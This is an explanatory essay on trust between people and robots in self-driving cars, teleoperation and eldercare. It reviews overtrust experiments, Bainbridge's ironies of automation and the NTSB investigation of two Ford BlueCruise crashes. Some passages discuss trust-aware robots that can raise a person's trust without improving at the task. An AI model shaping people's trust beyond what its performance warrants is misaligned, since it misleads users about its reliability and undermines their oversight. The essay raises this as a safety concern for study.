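# Trust between people and robots in driving, dangerous work and eldercare: safety and responsibility

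## Who relies on whom: the three settings and the basic terms

Engineers, psychologists and philosophers study trust between people and robots. They ask how willing people are to leave a task to a machine that may fail at it, and whether that willingness fits what the machine can do. Much of the early research dealt with autopilots and the automatic control of industrial plants. The same questions now arise with cars that steer themselves, robots that work in dangerous places and robots that help look after older people.

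People can trust a machine too much or too little. Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

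### Three settings

A driver on a motorway switches on hands-free assistance. The car steers and controls its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver supervises, which means watching the road and taking over at once if the car does something wrong. She can see the traffic, and a display shows her that the system is on, but she may not be able to tell whether the software has detected a stationary lorry ahead. A driver monitoring system, usually a camera pointed at her face, estimates whether she is paying attention. She can override the car at any moment by braking or turning the wheel, provided she notices in time that she needs to.

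A technician in a control room, called the operator, guides a tracked robot through part of a nuclear plant where radiation would harm a person. He sees what the robot's cameras show, a flat and narrow picture that may arrive late. He can stop the robot as long as the connection works. But stopping is not always safe, because a robot that stops in a doorway may block the only way in, and nobody can walk over and move it.

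An older woman with some memory loss lives alone and receives care from a robot on her kitchen counter. At noon, it reminds her to eat lunch and take a white tablet. She cannot see the schedule behind the reminder, who entered it, or whether the robot has a record of the tablet she took at eleven. She can ignore the reminder or unplug the robot, but she has difficulty telling when the reminder is wrong because she would have to check it against the memory the robot is there to support.

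### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most researchers use a definition of trust from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because the first party expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other. Lee and See define trust slightly differently, as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

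The two definitions differ on whether trust is closer to a feeling or to an intention, but both distinguish it from the act of relying. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape an attitude (trust), which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow. Mayer and colleagues draw the same distinction in terms of risk. A person takes no risk by being willing to depend on someone until they actually do so.

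Trust and reliance can occur without each other, because other things also affect behaviour. The technician may think his robot's gripper is poor and use it anyway, because the alternative is to send in a colleague. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, notes that someone may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. People may also trust a system without using it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A driver who thinks well of her car's steering assistance may leave it off for a two-minute trip. This makes it hard to infer trust from how long a system was switched on, or to predict what people will do from a questionnaire about trust, which complicates the experiments that set out to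 measure overtrust.

Trustworthiness is how well a machine deserves trust for a given task in given conditions, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Mayer and colleagues, writing about people at work, trace trustworthiness to ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See adapt these to automation as performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (whether its way of working suits the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended). Ability at one task proves little about ability at another, which is why Mayer and colleagues insist that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" The same applies to robots. A robot that reads out a medicine schedule faultlessly may be unable to tell whether anyone has swallowed a tablet.

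Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do at each task. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust below it. They also distinguish the resolution of trust from its specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's capability changes, so someone who feels about equally confident in a good system and a bad one has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A driver with high specificity relies on the automated steering on a dry motorway but takes the wheel herself at roadworks in the rain, while one with low specificity trusts the car equally across functions and conditions.

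We have no reason to expect trust to become calibrated by itself. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) point out that trust depends on the person, the setting and the emotions involved as well as on the robot, so we can't infer how trustworthy a robot is from how much people trust it. First-hand experience can bring trust closer to trustworthiness. Mazzola and colleagues also want robots to communicate enough about their behaviour to give users good reason to trust them, which they call "justified trust".

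### Can people trust a machine, or only rely on it?

Many philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for robots. Most regard trust as reliance plus something more, though they disagree about what that is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry. The usual test comes from Annette Baier, who argued in 1986 that failed trust can amount to betrayal, whereas failed reliance is only a disappointment. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) repeats her example of Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. An alarm clock that fails to ring also disappoints without betraying anyone, and a robot seems more like an alarm clock than a friend. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) similarly asks what it would mean to feel betrayed by your car.

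Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. On his account, a person who trusts another party has confidence in it, believes it is competent, is vulnerable to it, could be betrayed by it, and thinks it acts from goodwill or a sense of obligation. AI can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. Ryan also worries that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it.

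Sociologists have a similar complaint about robots in particular. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) write that trust between two people requires mutual commitment, the possibility of betrayal, deference to the other's judgement, and the standing to make claims on each other. They find none of these between a person and a robot, and conclude that a sociologist could fairly accuse roboticists of a category error. But people often have moral expectations of robots anyway, and react to a breach much as they would if a person had committed it. Wacquez and colleagues therefore propose a broader notion of trust as a practical and largely unreflective way of engaging with a situation.

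Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that people trust even plain objects. By trust he means relying on something while putting its reliability out of mind, as a climber does with a rope or a walker with the ground. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes also relies on the ground, but tests each step and so does not trust it. One objection is that when an object fails, any sense of betrayal is really aimed at the manufacturer. Nguyen answers that a climber deciding about an old rope is considering whether it will still hold after the use it has had, not what the manufacturer intended.

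Nguyen's account of trust seems to me to capture something about driving that the others miss. A driver using hands-free assistance must rely on the car for an hour at a time while continuing to question it, even though little on the road gives her reason to.

Philosophers still disagree about trust in artificial intelligence. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, names some on both sides and proposes to start from reliance, which nobody disputes. Trust is then a measure of how efficiently a person relies on a system, and it is high when they get the benefit with little monitoring.

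Here "trust" has the meaning Mayer and colleagues gave it, extended to machines. They had in mind a party that seems to act with a will of its own; a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, they write, but does not trust the weather. Lee and See defend this extension by arguing that automation, though it has no intentions, embodies those of its designers, and that people readily attribute intentions to it. "Reliance" means leaving a task to the machine. Neither term implies that a robot can have duties. Any duties fall on the people who design, sell, install and use it, which answers the more serious half of Ryan's objection.

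### When relying is worth it

The choice to hand over a task has a simple arithmetic behind it. Let G be the gain if the machine succeeds and L the loss if it fails, and count doing the task oneself as zero. If the machine succeeds with probability p, relying on it is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. That figure is above zero only when

p > L / (G + L).

Suppose a driver's car can park itself in a tight space. The help is worth £5 to her, but a failed attempt scrapes the next car and costs her £495. The break-even chance of success is 495/500, or 99%, so a system that succeeds 98 times in 100 loses her £5 per use on average (0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 495 = −5). In an empty car park, where the worst result is a crooked car and £5 worth of annoyance, the break-even chance is only 50%.

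The rule treats the driver doing the task herself as worth zero, although she might scrape the car too. If doing it herself is worth S on average, the threshold becomes (L + S) / (G + L). If she would cause the same £495 scrape once in 200 attempts, S is about −£2.48 and the threshold falls to 98.5%, which the 98% system still does not meet.

Supervision changes the calculation much more. Suppose she keeps her foot over the brake and stops nine out of ten bad attempts before any contact. Leaving aside the effort of watching, the average cost of a failure drops to £49.50 and the threshold to about 91%, so the 98% system becomes worth using. This holds only while she keeps watching, and a long run of successes may lead her to stop. A system with a 98% success rate has a more than one-in-three chance of completing 50 attempts in a row without a failure.

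Mayer and colleagues describe a similar comparison without numbers, in which a person takes a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. The formula is a poor description of what people do. Lee and See note that such calculations help establish how much trust a person ought to have, while actual trust also depends on reputation, rules of thumb and feeling. The formula does show when poor calibration matters. Overtrust leads to a bad decision when the driver's estimate is above the threshold and the true chance is below it. If both are on the same side, her error doesn't change that choice. L must also include losses to other people, such as a pedestrian behind the car, which the person choosing may leave out.

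### Degrees of control

For cars, the engineering body SAE International sorts automation into six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency help. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed. Level 2, partial driving automation, controls both while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The hands-free assistance in the motorway example is Level 2. At Level 3 the car drives itself in limited conditions and the person may look away, but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over within its limits, which may be a particular city or kind of weather, and Level 5 has no such limits. The levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the car, not how well the car does its part.

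In teleoperation, a person controls a robot from a distance. The operator may direct every movement of a robot arm with a joystick, or may only pick a destination and let the robot work out its own route, acting more like a supervisor. Many arrangements fall between these extremes, and control may pass back and forth between operator and robot during a single job.

Trust-aware automation estimates how much a person trusts it and uses the estimate to choose what to do. It might infer trust from how often the person takes over, and respond with an explanation, a slower approach or an easier task first. Wacquez and colleagues want robots that can detect a breakdown of trust and choose a suitable repair, such as an apology or a change in behaviour.

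With an ordinary machine, calibration means that the person's trust moves towards what the machine can do. A trust-aware machine can also change that trust without getting any better at the task. For the driver, the technician and the woman in her kitchen, this raises the question of how such influence affects safety and their own judgement of the machine. The older definitions did not have to cover this.

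## Overtrust and undertrust in experiments

A machine designed to raise or lower someone's trust must first estimate whether that trust is too high or too low. Experimenters have trouble establishing this from people's behavior, because people follow robots for many reasons besides thinking well of them.

### What counts as overtrust

Trust can be simplified to a person's estimate of how likely a robot is to succeed at a task. Overtrust is then an estimate above the real chance, and undertrust is one below it. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, quote a broader definition, under which people also overtrust a robot when they underestimate the loss that a failure would cause. The difference matters in staged emergencies, where someone may judge a robot's error rate correctly but take the fire for a drill. That person overtrusts the robot under the broader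 definition, but not as the term is used here, which covers only mistakes about the robot.

Researchers usually cannot directly observe a person's estimate of a system's capabilities. Ullrich and colleagues therefore treat use of a system beyond its capabilities as a stand-in for overtrust, but warn that habit and other factors also affect use. In *Overtrusting robots* (2021), Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues complain that the field lacks a shared framework for the concept.

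Behaviour that looks like overtrust can have several other causes. Automation bias is the tendency to side with a machine when other information contradicts it. Complacency is a loss of attention in which people stop checking a machine that has worked well for a long time. Both often accompany overtrust, but a tired or busy person may also stop checking a machine she has doubts about. Obedience to authority doesn't require any belief in the machine's ability. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, volunteers gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to carry on. A person may follow a robot's instructions for the same reason, especially if she thinks they come from the experimenter.

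A person may also follow an unreliable robot because she has nothing better to rely on. If she has a 20% chance of finding her way out of a smoky building alone, following a robot that is right 40% of the time doubles her chances, and she can choose to follow it knowing exactly how often it is wrong. To show overtrust, an experiment has to give people a better option and establish that they rejected it because they overestimated the robot.

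### The mock fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2016) asked whether people would follow a robot out of a burning building after watching it get lost. They recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without mentioning an emergency. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, participants expected to follow a robot to a conference room and take a reading test, and knew that the team was also testing how well the robot guided people.

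The robot had a red wheeled base, a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" and two arms fitted with lights. A hidden researcher controlled it. The main experiment had 26 participants, with 13 in each of two groups according to Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. For one group, the robot went straight to the conference room. For the other, it first entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice, as the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes.

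Once a participant was in the room with the door closed, the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) describes a buzzer and the words "Evacuate! Smoke! Evacuate!" When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, with its arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Participants had not seen this exit before, and it had no exit sign. They could also have left by the front door, which had a sign and which they had used to come in, but all 26 followed the robot.

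The team then ran 16 more people through three smaller variations to find out what would stop people following the robot. In some sessions, the robot broke down on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the participant it had broken. In another variation, with six participants, the robot pointed during the emergency towards a dark room that was blocked by furniture and had no visible exit. Most of the six still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette gave the totals for all 42 participants in a radio interview, WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016). Thirty-seven followed the robot, two stood beside it, and three walked to the front door and asked the experimenter what was going on. In the variations alone, 11 of the 16 followed. The only way the team found to put people off was to have the robot make mistakes during the emergency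 itself.

These groups are small. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had just got lost, there would be about a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 13 would refuse.

### Why did they follow?

Participants may have guessed that they were safe. Wagner's slides report that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their ratings of their own confusion changed noticeably. In a later review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) concedes that a convincing sham emergency is hard to create when people know they are in an experiment, and that word of it spreads quickly on a campus. A participant who realized the smoke was staged risked nothing by following the robot, so her choice is weak evidence of how reliable she thought it was.

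The participants may also have followed the robot to please the experimenters, who had asked them to follow it a few minutes earlier. The researchers raised this possibility, along with politeness, a belief that following was necessary to finish the study, and young people's confidence in technology. They could not tell from their data which of these applied. All 42 participants met the robot, so the experiment does not show how many would have followed a human guide or a lit arrow to the same back door.

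Following the robot could even have been the sensible choice. The robot was labeled as being for emergencies, and a building's owner might well give such a robot information about the fire that visitors lack. In the main experiment, it pointed to a real exit. One failure also doesn't have to change a person's mind. Suppose a participant starts out as confident as if she had watched the robot succeed nine times in ten. After one more failure, her confidence would fall to nine in eleven, or 82%, which may still be better than her chances of guessing where the fire is.

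The team replied that people still believed in the robot's stated purpose after watching it fail at a related task, which the team found concerning. Wagner told the Georgia Tech Research Institute that people seem to think robots know more about the world than the robots actually do. The dark-room test supports this better than the main experiment because the robot's advice already looked bad when people received it. But the test involved only six people, and some of them may have been waiting for the robot or the staff to tell them more.

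According to Wagner's slides, few participants noticed the exit sign, because they were concentrating on the robot. Automation bias, in the strict sense of siding with a machine against contrary information, is therefore a poor description of what most of them did. Their distraction is also a safety problem, whatever they believed about the robot, because a moving, brightly lit machine can draw attention away from a building's existing signs.

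The researchers suspected that the robot had become an "authority figure". A University of Toronto experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that 32 people aged 18 to 41 worked with Pepper, a humanoid robot presented either as the experimenter or as a human experimenter's assistant. People were more willing to accept the robot's help when it was presented as the assistant. The experiment did not involve an evacuation, though, and people may want someone in charge when an alarm is sounding.

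### Evacuations on a screen

Simulations let researchers test far more people. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited participants online and sent them through two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. The robot led some people straight to the exit in about 30 seconds, took others on a 90-second detour, and left the rest in a corner with no exit in sight. It performed the same way in both mazes, though participants did not know that it would.

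In one version, with 106 people, a $1 bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds and ran out after 90. In the other, 129 people had 60 seconds to get out of a building and "survive". The instructions said that people without a robot typically earned about 50 cents in the first version and survived about half the time in the second. The mock fire gave participants no such estimate of how they would do without a robot.

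Wagner's review describes another virtual experiment, in which a robot offered to guide people out after making mistakes or making none. In one condition, the robot led them the whole way, and in another, stationary robots each pointed them to the next. The table gives the results when no crowd was present.

| Experiment | Followed or used the robot after good guidance | After poor guidance |
|---|---|---|
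| Mock fire in a real building | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Maze with a cash bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Maze with a simulated emergency | 29 of 30 | about half of 60 |
| Virtual evacuation, robot leads the way | 75% | 60% |
| Virtual evacuation, robots point the way | 27% | 19% |

When a crowd ran in the opposite direction, 45% of participants followed a robot that led the way and had made no mistakes, but fewer than 12% followed one that had made mistakes. People take a robot's record into account, but other people influence them more. Participants in the mock fire had no crowd to copy.

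Ullrich and colleagues suggest that a sense of real danger increases overtrust, perhaps because frightened people are glad to hand over responsibility. The low realism ratings in the mock fire make this doubtful. The physical presence of the robot or the experimenters could account for the difference. Wagner reports that his laboratory's physical experiments have only partly confirmed its simulations.

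Later experiments have not settled the question. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found in simulation that people were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd if it explained its directions. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reported a physical evacuation with 14 people, but used it to predict how evacuees move.

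*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes the design that answers the objections most directly. Early in the session, the robot tells participants that they may leave by any exit and has them lead the way out of a building. It later makes two obvious navigation errors. Then a fire or a gunman appears, and the robot heads away from clearly marked exits. Participants who follow it have little reason to think that the rules require them to. Wagner and colleagues published the design before they had results.

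### Odd requests from a faulty robot

In another widely discussed experiment, reported in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) invited 40 people, 22 women and 18 men aged 19 to 60, to a house in Hertfordshire that their university uses for robot research. Each was supposedly visiting a friend for lunch, but the friend was out and a robot assistant received them instead. The robot worked properly in one condition, while in the other it carried out the wrong selection and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

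The robot then asked the visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and use a password it supplied for the friend's account. People who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they complied about as much as the others. Compliance did depend on the kind of request, including whether its effects could be undone, as they could for the discarded letters but not for the juice.

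A companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), sorts participants' explanations into categories that could overlap. Twenty-six of the 40 (65%) described following instructions more or less automatically, which the paper calls "autopilot mode". Six (15%) expressed regret. Eight (20%) mentioned that they were in an experiment, and the true number may be higher because nobody asked about this directly. Some participants brought up Milgram unprompted, and some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher.

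This result is better evidence of compliance than of overtrust. A visitor who waters a plant with orange juice at a robot's request isn't relying on the robot to do anything, and need not think it competent. She may think the owner has odd habits, or that the researchers will replace the plant. The experiment does show that a person can notice a robot's faults, rate it lower for them, and still do as it asks, which is worrying if the robot hands out medicine in someone's home.

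People's knowledge that they are in an experiment cannot explain every such result. Wagner's slides summarise a 2017 study by Booth and colleagues, in which a robot asked students to let it into a secure dormitory. The students had recently received a security warning and did not know that they were being studied. When the robot had an excuse for entering, 80% opened the door. In later interviews, 15 said they had thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those had let it in anyway. But Booth said in an interview for Robohub's *In automation we trust* that one student had admitted opening the door to get a video for Snapchat, so what looks like trust can be curiosity.

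### Undertrust and early failures

People who stop using a robot after it fails do not necessarily undertrust it. In the mazes, the robot always performed as it had the first time, so those who abandoned a bad guide were right to do so. Robinette and colleagues also cite experiments by Desai and colleagues, in which operators could take over from a robot's autonomous mode. Operators typically stopped using that mode when the robot performed poorly. Whether this was undertrust depends on how well they drove the robot by hand.

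Turning down a robot before having any experience of it is a clearer sign of undertrust than dropping a good one, because some people who dropped a good robot had no complaint about it and just wanted to try the second maze themselves. In the maze with the cash bonus, 15% declined the robot at the outset. In the emergency version 30% did, and many said they were unwilling to let their survival depend on a machine.

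*A matter of consequences* describes two studies of how a robot's errors affect people's trust in it. In one, 154 people responded to an interactive storyboard, and in the other, six people met a physical robot repeatedly over three weeks. Errors reduced trust most when they came at the beginning and when their consequences were severe. An early failure can therefore produce undertrust in a robot that is reliable over the long run, because a person who gives up on it never sees its later successes.

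A long run of successes, by contrast, raises people's trust in a robot. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their cat. Each day they chose between an enjoyable excursion and a dull drive to a village, where they could check on the cat and call for help if necessary. The robot worked almost flawlessly until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row. If participants had gone on the excursions on those days, the cat died. Trust ratings rose quickly during the good weeks, and people checked less and less often. Demonstrations of the robot's skill and reports from other users had little lasting effect compared with participants' own experience.

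The drop in checking is complacency, and Ullrich and colleagues compare it to drivers' use of automated steering before several real crashes. It is harder to say when checking less often became a mistake, because it is a reasonable response to three weeks without a serious problem. The experiment reproduces the situation in which overtrust grows, but participants were weighing the needs of an imaginary cat against an imaginary safari, so the results are weak evidence of how often a real owner would check.

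### What people say and what they do

In the mazes, participants chose whether to rely on the robot and also reported whether they had trusted it when they chose, so trust and reliance can be compared directly. Robinette and colleagues measured the agreement between the two with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two yes-or-no answers are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. In the second round, phi was 0.42 with the cash bonus and 0.75 in the simulated emergency.

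The figure was lower in the bonus version because 23 of the 67 people who used the robot again did not say that they trusted it, compared with about a fifth in the emergency version. Many of the 23 were curious, and some thought a poor guide was better than none. Only about half of all participants had named money as their main motive. Robinette and colleagues conclude that small cash bonuses are a poor way to create risk in trust experiments. The higher figure also needs some caution, since participants answered the trust question after finishing the maze, when they knew how the robot had done.

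A questionnaire can also fail to show how a fault affects behaviour. In the Hertfordshire house, compliance did not fall even though ratings did. Wagner reports that recordings of people's movements in virtual evacuations often conflict with their own accounts. Some people set off towards the robot's exit and then changed their minds and followed the crowd, which a count of followers would not show. So a questionnaire is a fair guide to reliance when people have something at stake and no other motive for using the robot, but few experiments meet both conditions.

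### What moves trust, and in whom

Robinette and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues that pooled the results of 11 papers. Of the factors studied, the robot's performance had the strongest association with trust, but the correlation was 0.34, which means that performance was associated with only about 12% of the variation in trust (0.34 squared).

How much people trust a robot depends partly on their personality. Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, found that conscientious and agreeable people, and those inclined to think well of others, tended to trust a robot more in an emergency. They also found that people lost more trust in a robot when it made larger errors.

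A robot's manner can also affect how much people trust it. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people solved puzzles with a small robot that ran without a hidden operator. One version offered encouragement and help when it detected hesitation or frustration; the other mostly waited for questions. People reported more trust in the responsive version, although they did not reliably solve the puzzles better with it. The difference in trust shrank when the robot had trouble understanding speech. This was a pilot study with a modest sample and incomplete random assignment, but it suggests that a robot can gain trust without improving at its task.

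Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) report that people tend to see a motionless robot's mistake as a technical fault, but judge the same mistake by a lively, expressive robot more as they would a person's bad behaviour. Designers who add expressions to protect a robot's reputation may therefore make its errors harder to forgive.

Heron and Lau also describe weaknesses in the wider literature. Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire after a short, tightly controlled and often scripted session. Many also use a hidden operator, so participants never experience the misheard words and slow responses of a robot working by itself. The mock fire study used a hidden operator and mostly student participants. The maze research used a broader group of online workers, with an average age of about 31, who spent only minutes with a simulated robot. The three-week study with a physical robot had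 six participants.

Older people are almost absent from these experiments. The oldest visitor to the Hertfordshire house was 60, and participants in the Toronto study were no older than 41. Wagner lists age, mobility and disability among the factors that may affect whether someone follows a robot out of a building, but the evacuation results do not separate people by any of them. Salem and colleagues worry about a person with dementia who takes the same dose several times because a broken robot keeps reminding her. Their participants' readiness to follow instructions makes that plausible, but we can't tell from it how likely that is. An older person with years of experience of her own medicines might refuse sooner than a student would, but someone who can't remember her last dose might have no reason to object.

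## Supervising automated cars, and riding in cars with no driver

The people in the mock fire and the mazes decided once or twice whether to follow a robot. A driver using partial automation has to keep deciding whether to rely on the car, because it steers and controls its speed while she remains responsible for noticing when it goes wrong. In a car with no driver, nobody inside has that responsibility, and riders depend on people they will never meet.

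### What a supervising driver has to do

A supervising driver has to notice hazards on the road and check that the car is reacting to them. If the car fails to detect a stopped lorry, it holds its speed and stays in its lane, as it would on an empty road. The driver must see the lorry herself, realise that it isn't moving, and decide how long to give the car before she brakes. That last decision takes time, and someone driving by hand doesn't have to make it.

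A driver has little time to respond to a hazard. At 75 mph, a car covers about 110 feet a second. If she takes 1.5 to 2 seconds to respond and then brakes as hard as a modern car can on a dry road, she has to notice a stopped vehicle three to four seconds before she would reach it.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reviews the research behind those response times. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds away just after drivers looked up from something inside the car. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds on average and collided more often. They were driving manually,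 so they didn't also have to wonder whether the car would brake for them.

Drivers are also slower to see what they do not expect. Wolfe and colleagues showed people brief clips of driving, half of which contained a hazard, and viewers usually needed less than half a second to spot it. When Kosovicheva and colleagues put a hazard in only 1% of the clips, viewers missed it 57% of the time. A driver supervising a reliable car is watching for even rarer events, which become less frequent as the car improves.

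A person supervising an automated car also gets little practice, because she doesn't steer and brake throughout a journey as someone driving by hand does. She may go months without an emergency, and then has to take over when the driving is hardest.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation tends to leave people with a job of this kind. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave operators whatever tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators usually end up monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Their remaining work is also harder than it was before automation removed the easy parts.

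Taking over requires physical skills, which fade without use. An operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be experienced at running it, yet he takes over only when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual. He also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has to take over at once has very little information to act on.

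Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plants sometimes had operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

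Her remedies included regular spells of manual control and practice on simulators, but she thought neither would help with failures that develop within a few seconds. Those need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines an irony, in Bainbridge's sense, as a solution that makes a problem worse. It extends the idea to human factors engineers' own remedies, such as training, procedures and further automation. Driver monitoring is one of those remedies, and two crashes in 2024 tested it.

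### The two BlueCruise crashes

BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel only on certain mapped highways. Both crashes involved a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode at night, and the NTSB investigated them together.

The first happened on 24 February 2024 on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford's driver, a 44-year-old man, was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in his lane. Investigators could not establish why, but its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the state's legal limit, which may have been a factor. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and the Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or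 steered away. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead without automation had seen it and changed lanes.

Eight days later, a 23-year-old woman drove a Ford through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at about 72 mph, where the limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford struck the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found the active compound in cannabis. Two seconds before the impact, the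 Ford's camera photographed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. She was not on a call, but investigators never got access to the phone to check whether she was using it for something else.

Her speed also gave her less time to react. The road curved over a slight crest, so the Elantra would have been visible for about five seconds at 71 mph and nearly eight at the speed limit. A car ahead of her had swerved around the stopped vehicles, which probably left her even less time to see them. That car's driver saw the danger but still lost control and hit the barriers.

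Ford designed the adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving. At that speed, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing is also dangerous. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that brakes only at the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the combined radar and camera data registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to respond to a stationary vehicle in such conditions.

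This would have been hard for any driver to learn from experience. When a car slows smoothly behind moving traffic every day, its owner gets good evidence of how it handles that situation, but almost none of how it will respond when it approaches a stationary car at 70 mph. In Lee and See's terms, the driver needs trust with high specificity, but neither the manual nor ordinary use provides the information needed for it.

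The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation led to the drivers' distraction in both crashes. The evidence is stronger for San Antonio, where the driver was sober as far as police could tell, had owned the car from new and had driven it nearly 12,000 miles. The drunk driver in Philadelphia might also have used her phone in an ordinary car, though she would have had to steer it. The NTSB interviewed neither driver and inferred their trust in the automation from their behaviour. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

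Only parts of Bainbridge's argument fit these crashes. The half-hour limit on attention explains little, since the crashes came in the 26th and 16th minutes after the drivers had started their cars, and both drivers seem to have chosen to look at something else. The crashes also provide no evidence about fading skills, because neither driver attempted a manoeuvre. Her claim that people stop monitoring a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time fits San Antonio well. Her warning about fast failures fits both crashes, because each car needed an automatic response that could stop it within seconds, and the manufacturer did not expect the cars' existing response to work.

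### How the driver monitor failed

Each Ford had a camera on the steering column, pointed at the driver's face. Software used the position of her head and eyes to work out which zone she was looking at, such as the windshield, the instrument panel or the central screen. Only looking at the windshield counted as attentive. When she looked away from it, a timer started. After five seconds, the car displayed a warning and sounded a chime. If she was looking at the instrument panel, the chime came three seconds after the warning. If she still didn't look up, the warnings became more insistent, and eventually the car slowed to about 6 mph or stopped.

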